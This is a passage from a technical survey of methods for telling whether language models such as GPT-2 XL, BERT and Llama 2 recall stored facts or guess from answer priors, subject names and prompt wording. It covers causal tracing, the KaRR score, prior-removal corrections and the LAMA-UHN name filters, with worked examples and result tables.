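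With "ice" in the prompt, the model would predict "hockey" whichever player is named, so the flag for prompt bias is correct. But if the model itself wrote "ice" after reading the player's name, it may have recalled the sport then. To check, the experimenter should cut the prompt back to "plays the sport of" and compare the probability of "ice" with and without the name.

The same procedure produced eight items containing the word "not". In one, GPT-2 XL completes "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of" with "medicine". The item counts as correct because the right word appears, even though the completed sentence is false.

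Other wordings favour a particular answer less obviously. When the prompt ended "is affiliated with the religion of" and noise raised the answer's probability, the answer was always "Islam". Meng and colleagues had noticed a similar case in their data, where GPT-2 XL seemed to use the word "performing" to guess that a musician played the piano.

### Causal tracing on sorted answers

Meng and colleagues developed the noise test as the first half of causal tracing, a method for finding which parts of a network matter for an answer. In the second half, they run the noised prompt again but restore one internal state to its value from the clean run. The resulting rise in the answer's probability is that state's indirect effect. They repeat this for every layer and token position, then average over many facts.

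In GPT-2 XL, one of the strongest effects was at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15. Restoring that state recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the total effect. MLP sublayers contributed most of this recovery, and the researchers proposed that those in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar site in four diffusion models.

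Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 completions from each of their four groups. Only exact recall had a clear peak at the last subject token in the middle layers, and no single position was decisive for heuristics.

They then traced a mixture of 330 recalled answers, 340 heuristics and 330 guesses, and the familiar peak returned, even though two-thirds of the sample came from groups that don't have it. The researchers suggest that recalled answers may dominate the average because the model gives them higher probabilities. They don't claim that the original experiment used such a mixture, but its average would have looked much the same if it had. Sorting the answers therefore strengthened the evidence that these sublayers take part in recall, while giving less reason to extend that finding to all correct answers.

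Noise may also exaggerate the peak. Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects in 145 pairs of prompts and found that the peak in GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps.

The traces might also help classify answers. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to use the traces to sort completions into the four groups, and it was right 72–78% of the time, against 25% by chance. However, all the heuristics examples had invented subjects, while all the recall examples had popular real ones. The classifier may have learned to detect familiar names, which is easier than detecting whether the model has stored a particular fact.

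### KaRR

Dong and colleagues score each fact with the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio, or KaRR, which compares the answer's probability with two averages:

$$\text{KaRR}=\sqrt{\frac{P(o\mid s,r)}{\mathbb{E}_{S}\,P(o\mid S,r)}\times\frac{P(o\mid s,r)}{\mathbb{E}_{R}\,P(o\mid s,R)}}$$

For the fact (William Shakespeare, occupation, playwright), the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the probability of the answer given the subject and relation, combining several wordings and counting aliases such as "dramatist".
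2. Divide it by the average probability of the same answer for other subjects, as in "Dante worked as a".
3. Divide the probability from step 1 by the average for other relations, as in "Shakespeare married a".
4. Take the geometric mean of the two ratios, and count the fact as known if the result exceeds 22.

Suppose the model gives "playwright" a probability of .30 for Shakespeare's occupation, and averages of .01 for other people's occupations and .02 for other relations. The ratios are 30 and 15, and their geometric mean is 21.2, so the fact narrowly fails the test.

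The subject ratio serves the same purpose as a masked prompt. The relation ratio addresses a shortcut that a masked prompt can't expose, such as giving "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace because the word is probable in any sentence about him. In that case, the relation ratio will be low. But most other relations call for a different type of answer. Almost any occupation is more probable after "worked as a" than after "married a", so the relation ratio also increases when the model predicts the right type of word.

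Because KaRR multiplies the two ratios, a high relation ratio can make up for a low subject ratio. A fact can pass even when the name makes no difference, if the relation ratio exceeds 22², or 484. In the religion example, Subject A's name raises the probability of "Christian" only from .70 to .72. If "Christian" has an average probability of .001 in other sentences about A, the ratios are 1.03 and 720. KaRR is then 27, so the fact counts as known. Subject C's name raises the probability from .70 to .98, but if C is a theologian, "Christian" might have an average probability of .004 in other sentences about C. The ratios would then be 1.4 and 245, and KaRR would be 18.5. The fact would count as unknown, although the evidence of recall is much stronger for C than for A.

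Dong and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. WizardLM 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, scores 1.13% with the subject ratio alone, 50.24% with the relation ratio alone and 16.90% with both. If the threshold was 22 in each case, most of the facts that WizardLM "knew" had a subject ratio below 22.

The subject ratio alone would not solve the problem, because it cannot exceed one divided by the prior. With a threshold of 22, no answer with a prior above 4.5% could pass, which would rule out all four religions in the example.

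The combined score also has a ceiling. A documentation page on PyPI, the Python package index, gives an example in which (France, capital, Paris) scores 3.34 and counts as unknown. A weak model may not know the capital of France, but the fact could count as unknown for a strong model too. If a model gave "Paris" an average probability of .02 for the capitals of other countries and .20 for other relations involving France, then even a probability of .95 for the capital of France would produce a KaRR of only 15.

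Dong and colleagues chose the threshold of 22 so that the share of facts KaRR counted as known matched the share that people judged GPT-2 XL to know, in a sample of 200. It may not suit another model or another mix of relations. By default, they sample only four subjects or relations for each average. If one of the four is another well-known playwright, the average could rise to 0.2, and the subject ratio for Shakespeare could then not exceed 5.

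### What KaRR's tests establish

Dong and colleagues checked KaRR against human judgement on 410 facts. Three people wrote prompts for each fact, and three others marked whether GPT-2 XL's responses showed knowledge of it. Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation, was 0.43 between KaRR and the average mark, compared with 0.32 for the answer's average probability over several prompts and 0.17 for whether the top answer was correct. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.43 means that KaRR and the human raters ordered about 72% of pairs of facts the same way.

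This is moderate agreement, but the raters judged whether the model's responses were correct across different prompts, not whether a single answer was recalled. They would have given full marks to a default answer that happened to be correct every time.

The second test was aimed directly at default answers. Dong and colleagues collected GPT-2 XL's five most probable predictions for templates without subjects and found usable ones for 14 relations. They sampled 100 facts from each relation and replaced the correct answers with these defaults, which made the facts false. The table shows the percentage of false and true facts that each method accepted as known. (The figures for true facts follow from the differences that the paper reports.)

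| Method | False facts accepted (%) | True facts accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is the top prediction | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Answer is in the top ten | 64.29 | 16.98 |
| Average probability over prompts | 0.00 | 7.54 |
| KaRR | 1.94 | 16.88 |

Checking the top prediction was useless here because it accepted false facts as often as true ones. KaRR accepted nearly nine times as many true facts as false ones. Averaging the probability over prompts and requiring at least .13 accepted no false facts, even though this method doesn't divide by a baseline.

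So a ratio isn't necessary for rejecting false default answers, because averaging over wordings can lower their scores below the threshold. But averaging also accepted fewer than half as many true facts as KaRR. A fair comparison would lower averaging's threshold until it accepted 1.94% of the false facts, as KaRR did, but Dong and colleagues don't report that.

The test also leaves out cases where the default answer is correct, which are the cases that need the ratio. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of .30 as the native language of an unnamed person, in every wording. If it gives the same .30 for a particular French politician, averaging over prompts counts the fact as known, although the subject ratio is 1. The 0% is therefore good evidence for using several wordings, but it doesn't count against also comparing the result with a prior.

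Choosing relations with rare answers avoids much of the difficulty. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses only four of the 24 relations in a question-answering dataset: a product's manufacturer, a musician's label, a book's author and a person's spouse. These relations make the expected type of answer fairly clear, and they have many possible answers, so the prior for a typical answer is low and the ceiling is high. But this choice excludes relations such as profession, where a model can fall back on common answers and judging each answer would be most useful.

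### A rule with three verdicts

A yes-or-no rule has to put every unclear case on one side. It is safer to allow a third verdict, "undecided", and to replace the ratio of probabilities with a ratio of odds:

$$\omega=\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

As before, *p* is the answer's probability under the full prompt and *q* is its prior. For rare answers whose probability stays low, ω is close to the ordinary ratio *p*/*q*. For common answers, ω has no upper limit, because the odds keep growing as *p* approaches 1.

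The rule applies to correct answers:

1. Check the prompt for words that give the answer away, and cut it back if necessary.
2. Compute *q* with several placeholders and as an average over real subjects.
3. Return "recalled" if ω is at least 10 even with the highest of these priors.
4. Return "prior" if ω is at most 2 even with the lowest.
5. Return "undecided" in all other cases.
6. Repeat with other wordings, and change the verdict to "undecided" if they disagree.

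The table shows steps 3 to 5 for the religion example, using the lowest and highest priors from the earlier comparison of placeholders and assuming that each answer is correct. "Muslim" illustrates a moderate effect for Subject B, although it is not the model's top answer.

| Subject and answer | *p* | Range of *q* | Range of ω | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Christian | .72 | .62–.75 | 0.9–1.6 | Prior |
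| B, Muslim | .40 | .12–.22 | 2.4–4.9 | Undecided |
| C, Christian | .98 | .62–.75 | 16–30 | Recalled |

The verdict for C depends on a small difference in *p* near 1. If *p* were .96 instead of .98, the lowest ω would be 8 and the verdict would be "undecided". Agreement between wordings is therefore especially important for common answers.

A verdict of "recalled" needs two more checks. The first is to prompt the model with the same subject and a different relation that takes the same type of answer. For a birthplace, this could be the city where the person worked. If the original answer is almost as probable with the new prompt, the model may only associate the person with the city, and the verdict should be "undecided". This check keeps the useful part of KaRR's relation ratio without giving the model credit for recognising the type of answer. The second check is for name cues, which can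 produce a high ω even if the model hasn't stored the fact.

The cut-offs of 10 and 2 are as arbitrary as PrISM's top ten or KaRR's 22, so the experimenter should test them on the model being studied. Prompts about invented subjects show how often the rule returns "recalled" when there is nothing to recall. To estimate how often it misses real recall, the experimenter can use very famous subjects with common answers, which are facts the model has almost certainly learned.

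Whether to keep undecided answers depends on the purpose. A study of where the network stores facts can leave them out, since it needs clean examples more than a complete set. An estimate of the share of facts the model recalls has to include them, and can be given as a range from the share judged "recalled" to that share plus the undecided share.

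## Correcting predictions by removing the prior

The masked prompt can also be used to change a model's answers. If a strong default outweighs a fact the model has stored, dividing each answer's probability by its prior should make the stored fact the top answer. In the religion example, Subject B's top answer is "Christian", but "Muslim" has the higher probability relative to its prior, so the corrected answer is "Muslim".

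Removing the prior from a model's predictions can raise or lower accuracy even if the model has stored nothing about the subjects. Researchers have reported higher accuracy after such corrections and taken it as a sign that the prior was obscuring knowledge, but higher accuracy does not by itself show this.

### Dividing by the prior

Zhao and colleagues call their version contextual calibration. They mean calibration in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale, not of matching a model's confidence to its accuracy. They treat the model's probabilities as a vector **p** and the content-free prompt's probabilities as a vector **q**, and choose the answer with the highest value in

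$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{W}=\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{q})^{-1}, \quad \mathbf{b}=\mathbf{0}$$

The diagonal matrix **W** has entries 1/*q*, so it divides each answer's probability by that answer's prior, *q*. It gives every answer the same score when applied to the probabilities from the content-free prompt.

On LAMA's facts, the correction raised the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters from 14.0% to 22.7%, and that of the 175-billion-parameter model from 23.5% to 30.1%. With eight solved examples in the prompt, it made almost no difference (42.5% before and after for the small model, 63.8% and 63.6% for the large one). The models could answer with any of about 50,000 tokens, so much of the first gain may have come from demoting words like "the", which are probable after any subject and never correct. Solved examples show what type of answer is wanted,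 which would explain why the correction had so little effect when the prompt included them.

Dividing by the prior can give rare words very high ratios, so with a large vocabulary it may pick an unrelated word instead of a far more probable city. Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting the prior's probabilities worked better than dividing by them when the model could answer with any word, but dividing worked better when it chose from a short list of labels.

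Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, arrived at division from a different problem. A language model has to split its probability among all the ways of writing an answer. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada", but it prefers "Canada" if the first option is written "U.S. of A." They therefore scored each option by

$$\frac{P(o \mid \text{question})}{P(o \mid \text{domain premise})}$$

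The domain premise is a short string that indicates what type of answer should follow, such as "because" or "the answer is:". The logarithm of this score is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer, that is, the log ratio applied to whole strings. An unusual spelling of the answer lowers both probabilities in the ratio, so most of its effect cancels.

With the largest GPT-3, mutual-information scoring was the best method, or tied for best, on 10 of 16 test sets. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. Holtzman and colleagues found that the correct answers in ARC Easy include many stock phrases, which are probable even without the question. Dividing by the prior penalises such answers, so it lowers accuracy where they tend to be right.

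### Subtracting the masked prompt's vector

Xu and colleagues apply the correction inside the network. At the blank, a model computes a final vector *V*, which the output layer *E* converts into a score, or logit, for every word. They run the full prompt and the masked prompt, subtract one vector from the other, and pass the result to the output layer:

$$\tilde V = V_{t(s)} - V_{t(\square)}, \qquad \tilde L = E(\tilde V), \qquad \hat o = \arg\max_{o \in C} \tilde L(o)$$

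Subtracting the vectors is similar to dividing *p* by *q*. The output layer is linear, so subtracting the vectors also subtracts the logits, apart from any fixed bias that the layer adds for each word. The difference in logits equals log(*p*/*q*) plus a constant shared by all answers. Without the fixed biases, the method would therefore always choose the answer with the highest *p*/*q*.

For Llama 2, Xu and colleagues used "N/A" and moved the answer to the end of each template. When an answer had several tokens, they repeated the subtraction for each token, adding the tokens generated so far to the masked prompt.

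The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the correction, on the balanced WIKI-UNI and on LAMA.

| Model and prompts | WIKI-UNI, before | WIKI-UNI, after | LAMA, before | LAMA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, handwritten | 20.0 | 24.2 | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| BERT-base, LPAQA | 19.7 | 24.3 | 38.1 | 31.0 |
| BERT-base, AutoPrompt | 20.6 | 24.7 | 43.9 | 33.4 |
| BERT-base, OptiPrompt | 23.1 | 25.7 | 49.7 | 34.1 |
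| Llama 2 7B, handwritten | 27.5 | 31.9 | 51.9 | 48.4 |

(The paper gives OptiPrompt's uncorrected accuracy on LAMA as 49.4% in one place and 49.7% in another.)

The correction raises accuracy in every row on WIKI-UNI and lowers it in every row on LAMA. BERT-base's losses on LAMA are close to what a constant guess would score with the same prompts. OptiPrompt loses 15.6 points, and its constant guess scores 16.47%, while the handwritten templates lose 4.7 points, and their constant guess scores 5.23%. The correction also reduces the largest gap between the four kinds of prompt on LAMA from 12.6 points to 3.1.

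Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction improves retrieval on WIKI-UNI and removes points on LAMA that were due to the prior. They support this with the LAMA predictions that the correction turned from right to wrong. For AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, up to about 90% of these predictions were for facts whose answers had an above-average prior.

### The prior-shift rule

An earlier result in statistics predicts the same pattern. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then used on a population where few are sick. Its probabilities are wrong for that population, but a simple formula corrects them without retraining.

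For factual prompts, let *q*(*o*) be the model's prior and *r*(*o*) the share of test facts whose answer is *o*. Write $p^*$ for the probabilities that suit the test set. Bayes' theorem holds in both settings:

$$p(s \mid o) = \frac{p(o \mid s)\,p(s)}{q(o)}, \qquad p^*(s \mid o) = \frac{p^*(o \mid s)\,p^*(s)}{r(o)}$$

Now assume that only the frequencies of the answers differ, so that people whose native language is French, say, are the same mix of people in both settings. The two left-hand sides are then equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving gives

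$$p^*(o \mid s) = \frac{p(s)}{p^*(s)} \cdot \frac{r(o)}{q(o)}\; p(o \mid s) \;\propto\; p(o \mid s)\,\frac{r(o)}{q(o)}$$

The factor $p(s)/p^*(s)$ is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

On a balanced test set, *r* is constant and the rule reduces to dividing by the prior. If the test set's answers follow the model's prior, *r*/*q* is 1 and the predictions are best left unchanged. If the test set favors the default answer more than the prior does, the rule makes that answer even more probable.

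An example shows how much accuracy can change without any recall. Suppose a model has stored nobody's native language, and its prior is 80% "French" and 20% "English". Its only other information is how the name looks, which points to the right language 70% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the model gives "French" a probability of 90% for a French-looking name and 63% for an English-looking one, so it answers "French" for everyone. After division by the prior, it follows the name every time and is right about 70% of people, whatever the test set:

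| Test set | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half French, half English | 50 | 70 |
| 80% French, 20% English | 80 | 70 |

The correction gains 20 points on the balanced set and loses 10 on the skewed one, although the model has stored no facts in either case. Xu and colleagues' table shows the same pattern. The rule may also explain why OptiPrompt loses the most on LAMA. OptiPrompt was tuned on facts that resemble LAMA's, so its prior is probably close to LAMA's answer distribution, and there was less reason to remove it.

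Saerens and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes of artificial data. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, adjusting the outputs to the true frequencies, without changing the network, raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When the classes were equally common, the adjustment left accuracy at 87.0%.

In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) multiplied each label's probability in a prompted classifier by a weight, chosen so that the labels were equally likely on average over unlabelled texts. They showed that dividing by the prior approximates this weighting. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the language model FlanT5 scored 45.2% uncorrected, averaged over many prompt wordings. It scored 75.2% after division by the prior from an empty input,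 and 78.5% with their weights. The best possible weights, found using the correct answers, gave 79.4%.

The rule is exact only if the model's original probabilities are accurate. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested this on Whisper, a speech recogniser, in *The Null Token Knows*. They trained the part of its output that signals the end of a transcript on different proportions of clips without speech. If the rule held exactly, the model's score for stopping would rise by one unit for each unit increase in the log odds of such clips. It rose by 1.29 on average, with large differences between model sizes. Language models may also deviate from the rule, so it predicts the direction of a change in accuracy more reliably than the size.

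### Was the prior hiding knowledge?

To show that the correction also improves retrieval on LAMA, Xu and colleagues first deleted the facts whose answers were among the prior's top *k*, as they had done on WIKI-UNI. With *k* at 32 and handwritten templates, 15,832 of LAMA's 34,017 facts remained. As *k* increased, the correction went from lowering LAMA scores to raising them, reaching a gain of 10.8 points for LPAQA's prompts. On WIKI-UNI, the gain for handwritten templates grew from about 4 points to 8.1.

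This test favours the correction by construction. After the deletion, the 32 answers with the highest prior probability are wrong for every remaining subject, and the correction makes those answers less probable. In the prior-shift rule, the deletion sets *r* to zero for the answers with the highest *q*. If the French speakers were deleted from the native-language example, the uncorrected model would score 0% and the corrected one 70%, although neither recalls anything. Deleting the facts with unlikely answers instead would have made the correction look harmful.

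Xu and colleagues' better argument comes from individual errors. BERT-base names Intel as the developer of both iChat and Digital Negative, an image format, and the correction changes these answers to Apple and Adobe. It also changes the model's completion of "Albanians is affiliated with the ____ religion" from "Christian" to "Muslim". For this to happen, the word "Albanians" must have raised the score of "Muslim" much more than that of "Christian". The model's output therefore contained information about Albanians that was not visible in its top answer.

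The gains on WIKI-UNI more broadly support the view that accuracy based on top answers misses some of what a model has learned. A constant guess scores only about 1% there with handwritten templates, so the extra 4.2 points must come mostly from information in the subjects.

But this information need not be the fact in question. Two of the published examples are the ice hockey goaltenders Vladislav Tretiak and Tuukka Rask, whose positions BERT first gives as "midfielder" and "forward". The correction changes both to "goaltender". Few sports use that word, so its prior is probably low, and the name of any hockey player might raise its probability many times over. If the correction also gave "goaltender" for hockey forwards, it would have recovered the sport but not the position. Running the same prompt on hockey players in other positions would test this.

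Comparing pairs of subjects can also measure what the subjects contribute, without the need to choose a correction. Each pair has one French speaker and one English speaker, and the measure is the share of pairs in which the model gives the French speaker higher odds of "French" over "English" than it gives the English speaker. Dividing by the prior multiplies every subject's odds by the same number, so this share does not change. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about classification, where the correction only moves the threshold between labels and works if the model already ranks the examples well.

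### Training prompts to have no default

Tuned prompts tend to have stronger defaults than handwritten ones, and Wang and colleagues, in their 2023 work on object bias, tried to prevent this during tuning. Their method, MeCoD, leaves the language model unchanged and trains only the prompt's vectors, together with a small classifier that picks out the answers to even out. For each training fact, it runs the full prompt and the masked prompt, and minimises

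$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mlm}} - 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{me}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the correct answer. The second is the entropy of the masked prompt's predictions over likely answers, which the classifier selects from the top 300 words. Because this term is subtracted, training makes these predictions more even. The third term, a contrastive loss on the full prompt, moves the model's vector at the blank towards the correct answer's embedding and away from those of the favoured wrong answers.

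The table gives results for BERT-base. Entropy is calculated over the masked prompt's top ten words on LAMA, and its maximum is about 2.3. "Balanced facts" means ordinary tuning after reducing each relation's two most common answers to the frequency of the third.

| Tuning method | LAMA accuracy (%) | Entropy | WIKI-UNI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-tuning | 49.4 | 1.754 | 22.3 |
| P-tuning, balanced facts | 48.8 | 1.926 | 22.5 |
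| P-tuning with MeCoD | 50.4 | 2.141 | 22.9 |
| Prefix-tuning | 47.5 | 2.002 | 21.8 |
| Prefix-tuning, balanced facts | 42.3 | 2.159 | 21.4 |
| Prefix-tuning with MeCoD | 48.3 | 2.145 | 22.7 |

MeCoD raises the entropy substantially and improves accuracy by about one point. Unlike Xu and colleagues' subtraction, it doesn't lose accuracy on LAMA, probably because it still trains the full prompt to give correct answers on facts that are skewed like LAMA's.

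The more even masked predictions seem to contribute little to the small gain in accuracy. When Wang and colleagues left out the entropy term, P-tuning still scored 50.3%, although its entropy was only 1.808.

The entropy figures may also overstate the change. For the native-language relation, French ranked first, Russian second and English fifth with Prefix-tuning's masked prompt. After MeCoD, Russian ranked 213th, French 257th and English 279th. BERT's vocabulary is unlikely to contain 200 other languages, so many of the higher-ranked words were probably not languages. An even distribution over the top ten would then show little about which languages the model prefers.

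MeCoD also makes the masked prompt a less trustworthy baseline. It trains the prompt so that the model's predictions are even when mask tokens fill the subject's slot, but the model may still default to "French" for an unfamiliar name. Experimenters evaluating such a prompt should estimate its prior from real or invented names instead.

### How much of the prior to remove

A correction can also remove part of the prior. Raising *q* to a power α between 0 and 1 sets the strength:

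$$p_\alpha(o \mid s) \propto \frac{p(o \mid s)}{q(o)^{\alpha}}$$

An α of 0 leaves the predictions unchanged, and an α of 1 removes the whole prior. Under the prior-shift rule, a given α is correct when the test set's answers are distributed in proportion to $q^{1-\alpha}$. With the religion example's prior of .70/.15/.10/.05, an α of 0.75 would suit a test set of about 36% Christians, 24% Muslims, 22% Buddhists and 18% Jews.

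*AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes language models choose from a fixed list of options. The system removes the prior with a strength of 0.75, which Zhang and colleagues chose using 230 combinations of model and question with known answers. It estimates the prior by averaging over the inputs it has already processed. On two tasks with 20 options, removing the prior raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 75.2% and from 66.8% to 67.5%. On a larger test with 46,320 decisions, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% for one model and from 67.6% to 65.6% for another. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method assumes no answer is extremely common or rare. A strength that raises accuracy on one set of questions may therefore lower it on another.

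Zhou and colleagues instead learned the strength for each task from labelled examples, allowing values from −5 to 5. A negative strength reinforces the default. Learning the strength raised average accuracy across 13 tasks from 74.3% with full removal to 75.3%. The largest gain was from 75.0% to 83.9%, but accuracy fell slightly on several tasks.

The right strength depends on where the model's answers will be used:

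- **Full removal** suits a balanced benchmark, provided the estimate of the prior is reliable.
- **Partial removal** suits questions whose answers are uneven but less so than the prior. It is also safer when placeholders disagree about the prior. The experimenter should choose α on separate facts with a similar mix of answers.
- **No removal** is best when the answers are about as uneven as the prior. An assistant that gets questions about the sort of people its training text describes may be in this position, and removing its prior would make it wrong more often.

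Full removal is especially fragile when the name has little effect. Dividing Subject A's probabilities by the prior and rescaling gives .27 for "Christian", .24 for "Muslim", .23 for "Buddhist" and .26 for "Jewish", almost a four-way tie. If another placeholder gave "Christian" a prior of .75 and reduced the other three in proportion, the corrected answer would be "Jewish", and the correction would have replaced a sensible default with noise. Some placeholders instead understate the prior, as Guo and Yuan found in classification, and then even an α of 1 removes too little.

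If the experimenter knows how common each answer is, the prior-shift rule can use those frequencies directly, without α. The frequencies should come from a separate sample, because taking them from the test's answer key would leak information about the correct answers.

If the frequencies are unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate them from the unlabelled test cases. They start with the old prior, correct every prediction, average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate of *r*, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. On their artificial data, this procedure estimated a true share of 10% as 14.7% and gave 93.6% accuracy, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true share. But it needs a reasonably accurate classifier, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that it is guaranteed to find the true frequencies only if the classifier's probabilities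 are fully calibrated. So a model that recalls few of the facts in a test is poorly suited to estimating how common their answers are.

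## Clues in the subject that the masked prompt cannot detect

Masking the subject stops the model from using either what it has stored about a person or any hints in the person's name. Losing either one can change the prediction a lot, and this is the main reason people using the masked prompt wrongly conclude that a model has recalled a fact.

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, illustrate the problem with a quiz contestant who is asked for actors' native languages. The contestant correctly answers "French" for Jean Marais, but this is less impressive because Jean is a typical French name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant answers "Italian". BERT-base gave both of these answers. For three more French-speaking actors, Orane Demazis, Sylvia Lopez and Annick Alane, it answered "Albanian", "Spanish" and "English". The five names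 produced five different answers in the same template, so the names clearly affected the predictions, but only one answer was right.

### The answer inside the name

Some subjects contain the answer. A model can complete "Fiat Multipla is produced by" by copying the first word, without having stored anything about the car. The model gives "Fiat" a low probability on the masked prompt, so the ratio is high.

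Poerner and colleagues used a string match, ignoring capitals, to delete every LAMA item whose answer appears within the subject's name. This removed 12% of the items overall, but 81% of those about manufacturers and 75% of those for the relation "named after", which includes "Christmas Island is named after Christmas".

A string match between subject and answer misses answers that are spelled slightly differently in the subject. It catches "Australia" in "Australian Senate" but would miss "France" in "French Senate". Models that split words into short tokens can also copy only part of a name. Given a prompt about an invented town, "Limanaga, the capital city of", Llama 2 7B answered "Lim". For this reason, Saynova and colleagues compared the subject with the model's prediction rather than with the correct answer.

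### Names typical of a country or language

A name can also suggest an answer it doesn't contain. To find such cases, Poerner and colleagues asked BERT about the name alone:

1. Split the subject's name at the spaces, so that "Jean Marais" becomes "Jean" and "Marais".
2. Run the prompt "[X] is a common name in the following language:" for each part. For other relations, replace "language" with "city" or "country".
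3. Delete the item if the correct answer is among the top three predictions for either part.

This filter, applied to seven relations about people, removed over half of the items for native language, language used and nationality. For example, it dropped "Tommy Nilsson" because BERT's top prediction for "Nilsson" was "Swedish". The items that survived both filters make up LAMA-UHN, where UHN stands for "unhelpful names".

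The appendix to *E-BERT* (2020) gives scores for each relation. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows BERT-base's accuracy on the deleted items.

| Relation | Items before | Items after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Accuracy on deleted items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 | 191 | 85.6 | 31.4 | 99 |
| Named after | 645 | 160 | 61.6 | 5.0 | 80 |
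| Native language | 977 | 415 | 72.2 | 45.8 | 92 |
| Place of birth | 944 | 728 | 21.1 | 9.8 | 59 |

Across all relations, including some from a second part of LAMA called Google-RE, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the string match and to 20.2% after the name filter. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists six later models designed to hold more facts. These models also scored 6 to 9 points lower on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN than on that of LAMA.

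Most of the nine-point loss with ordinary names probably came from losing helpful clues, rather than from the remaining items being harder. Poerner and colleagues also replaced each name with a single vector that represents the person or thing, learned separately from Wikipedia's text and links. BERT then had no spelling to guess from, and its accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% when the same items were deleted.

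LAMA-UHN's score is still too low as a measure of how many facts BERT had stored. The filter deletes French speakers with French names, and BERT may well have learned the native language of some of them. It keeps people like Ceccaldi, whose names suggest a wrong answer and may lead BERT to give it even when it has stored the right one.

Poerner and colleagues consider a correct answer sufficient evidence of knowledge if neither part of the name suggests it. This goes too far, because their filter does not remove correct guesses that come from the object prior. If the model answers "French" by default, it will be right about every French speaker with an uninformative name. An experimenter therefore needs both the masked prompt, which detects guesses from the prior, and the name-only prompt, which detects guesses from the name.

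The wording of the name-only prompt matters too. Saynova and colleagues inserted the whole name and flagged an answer if it was among the top ten predictions. If the person is famous, this method can flag a fact the model has stored. The prompt "Barack Obama is a common name in the following country:" may draw "United States" because the model has stored facts about Obama. The filter could check 205 of GPT-2 XL's correct answers in CounterFact and flagged over 85% of them, so it did little to separate guesses from recall. Splitting the name, as Poerner and colleagues did, reduces this problem. The associations also differ between models, so each model needs its own run of the filter.

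### The type of subject

A subject's name often shows what kind of thing it is, and that alone can change the model's prediction. Cao and colleagues found this in the relations where masked and full predictions correlated least. The low correlation in these relations mostly reflected the kind of answer each subject called for, though it could be mistaken for evidence that the model was using what it knew about each subject.

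Cao and colleagues developed in-type rank, the correct answer's position among candidates of its own type, to study worked examples in prompts. It can also be used to compare masked and unmasked prompts. To find the type, they collected all the answers to a relation, followed Wikidata's "instance of" and "subclass of" links upwards, and chose the narrowest category that covered more than 80% of the answers. For a set that included Chicago, this was "city", since "big city" covered too few. If masking the subject lowers an answer's overall rank but not its in-type rank, the subject's name only helped the model to recognise the type of answer needed.

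In-type rank doesn't remove every type clue. A ski resort is more likely to be in Austria than in Denmark, even though both are countries. Replacing the name with a generic noun, as in "The ski resort is located in", tests for this. If "Austria" is about as probable as it was with the resort's name, the model needed only the information that the subject was a ski resort.

### Famous namesakes

A model can confuse an unknown person with a known one. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL linked the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and the invented "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec. Of five invented works that it linked to Japan, three had names containing "Berserk", the title of a well-known manga.

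A model can answer correctly about a real person because of what it learned about a namesake. Several members of the Bernoulli family were mathematicians, so a model that had learned about only one of them would be right about the others. To test for this, an experimenter can keep the surname and invent several first names. If "mathematics" is as probable for the invented Bernoullis as for Johann, the surname explains the answer. The name-only prompts would miss this clue because they cover countries, cities and languages, not professions.

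### What PrISM's filters leave unexplained

Invented subjects offer a direct test of filters like these, because every confident answer about them must come from some kind of shortcut, and a complete set of filters would identify it. In GPT-2 XL's answers about invented subjects, exactly one of PrISM's three filters explained 8,352 confident query–prediction pairs, and none explained another 1,771. Saynova and colleagues examined these 1,771:

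| Relation | Unexplained pairs |
|---|---|
| Capital of | 938 |
| Place of birth and citizenship | 790 |
| Country of origin | 23 |
| Field of work | 9 |
| Place of formation | 6 |

(The listed counts add up to 1,766.)

The subjects in the largest group, the "capital of" prompts, were invented towns with names that sounded West European, Central Asian and so on. The name filter works only for people, so it did not screen these names. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the model matched the sound of the town's name to a country. They suggest that some of the 790 pairs about people reflect strong associations, such as Trudeau with Quebec, while others may show weaknesses in the name filter.

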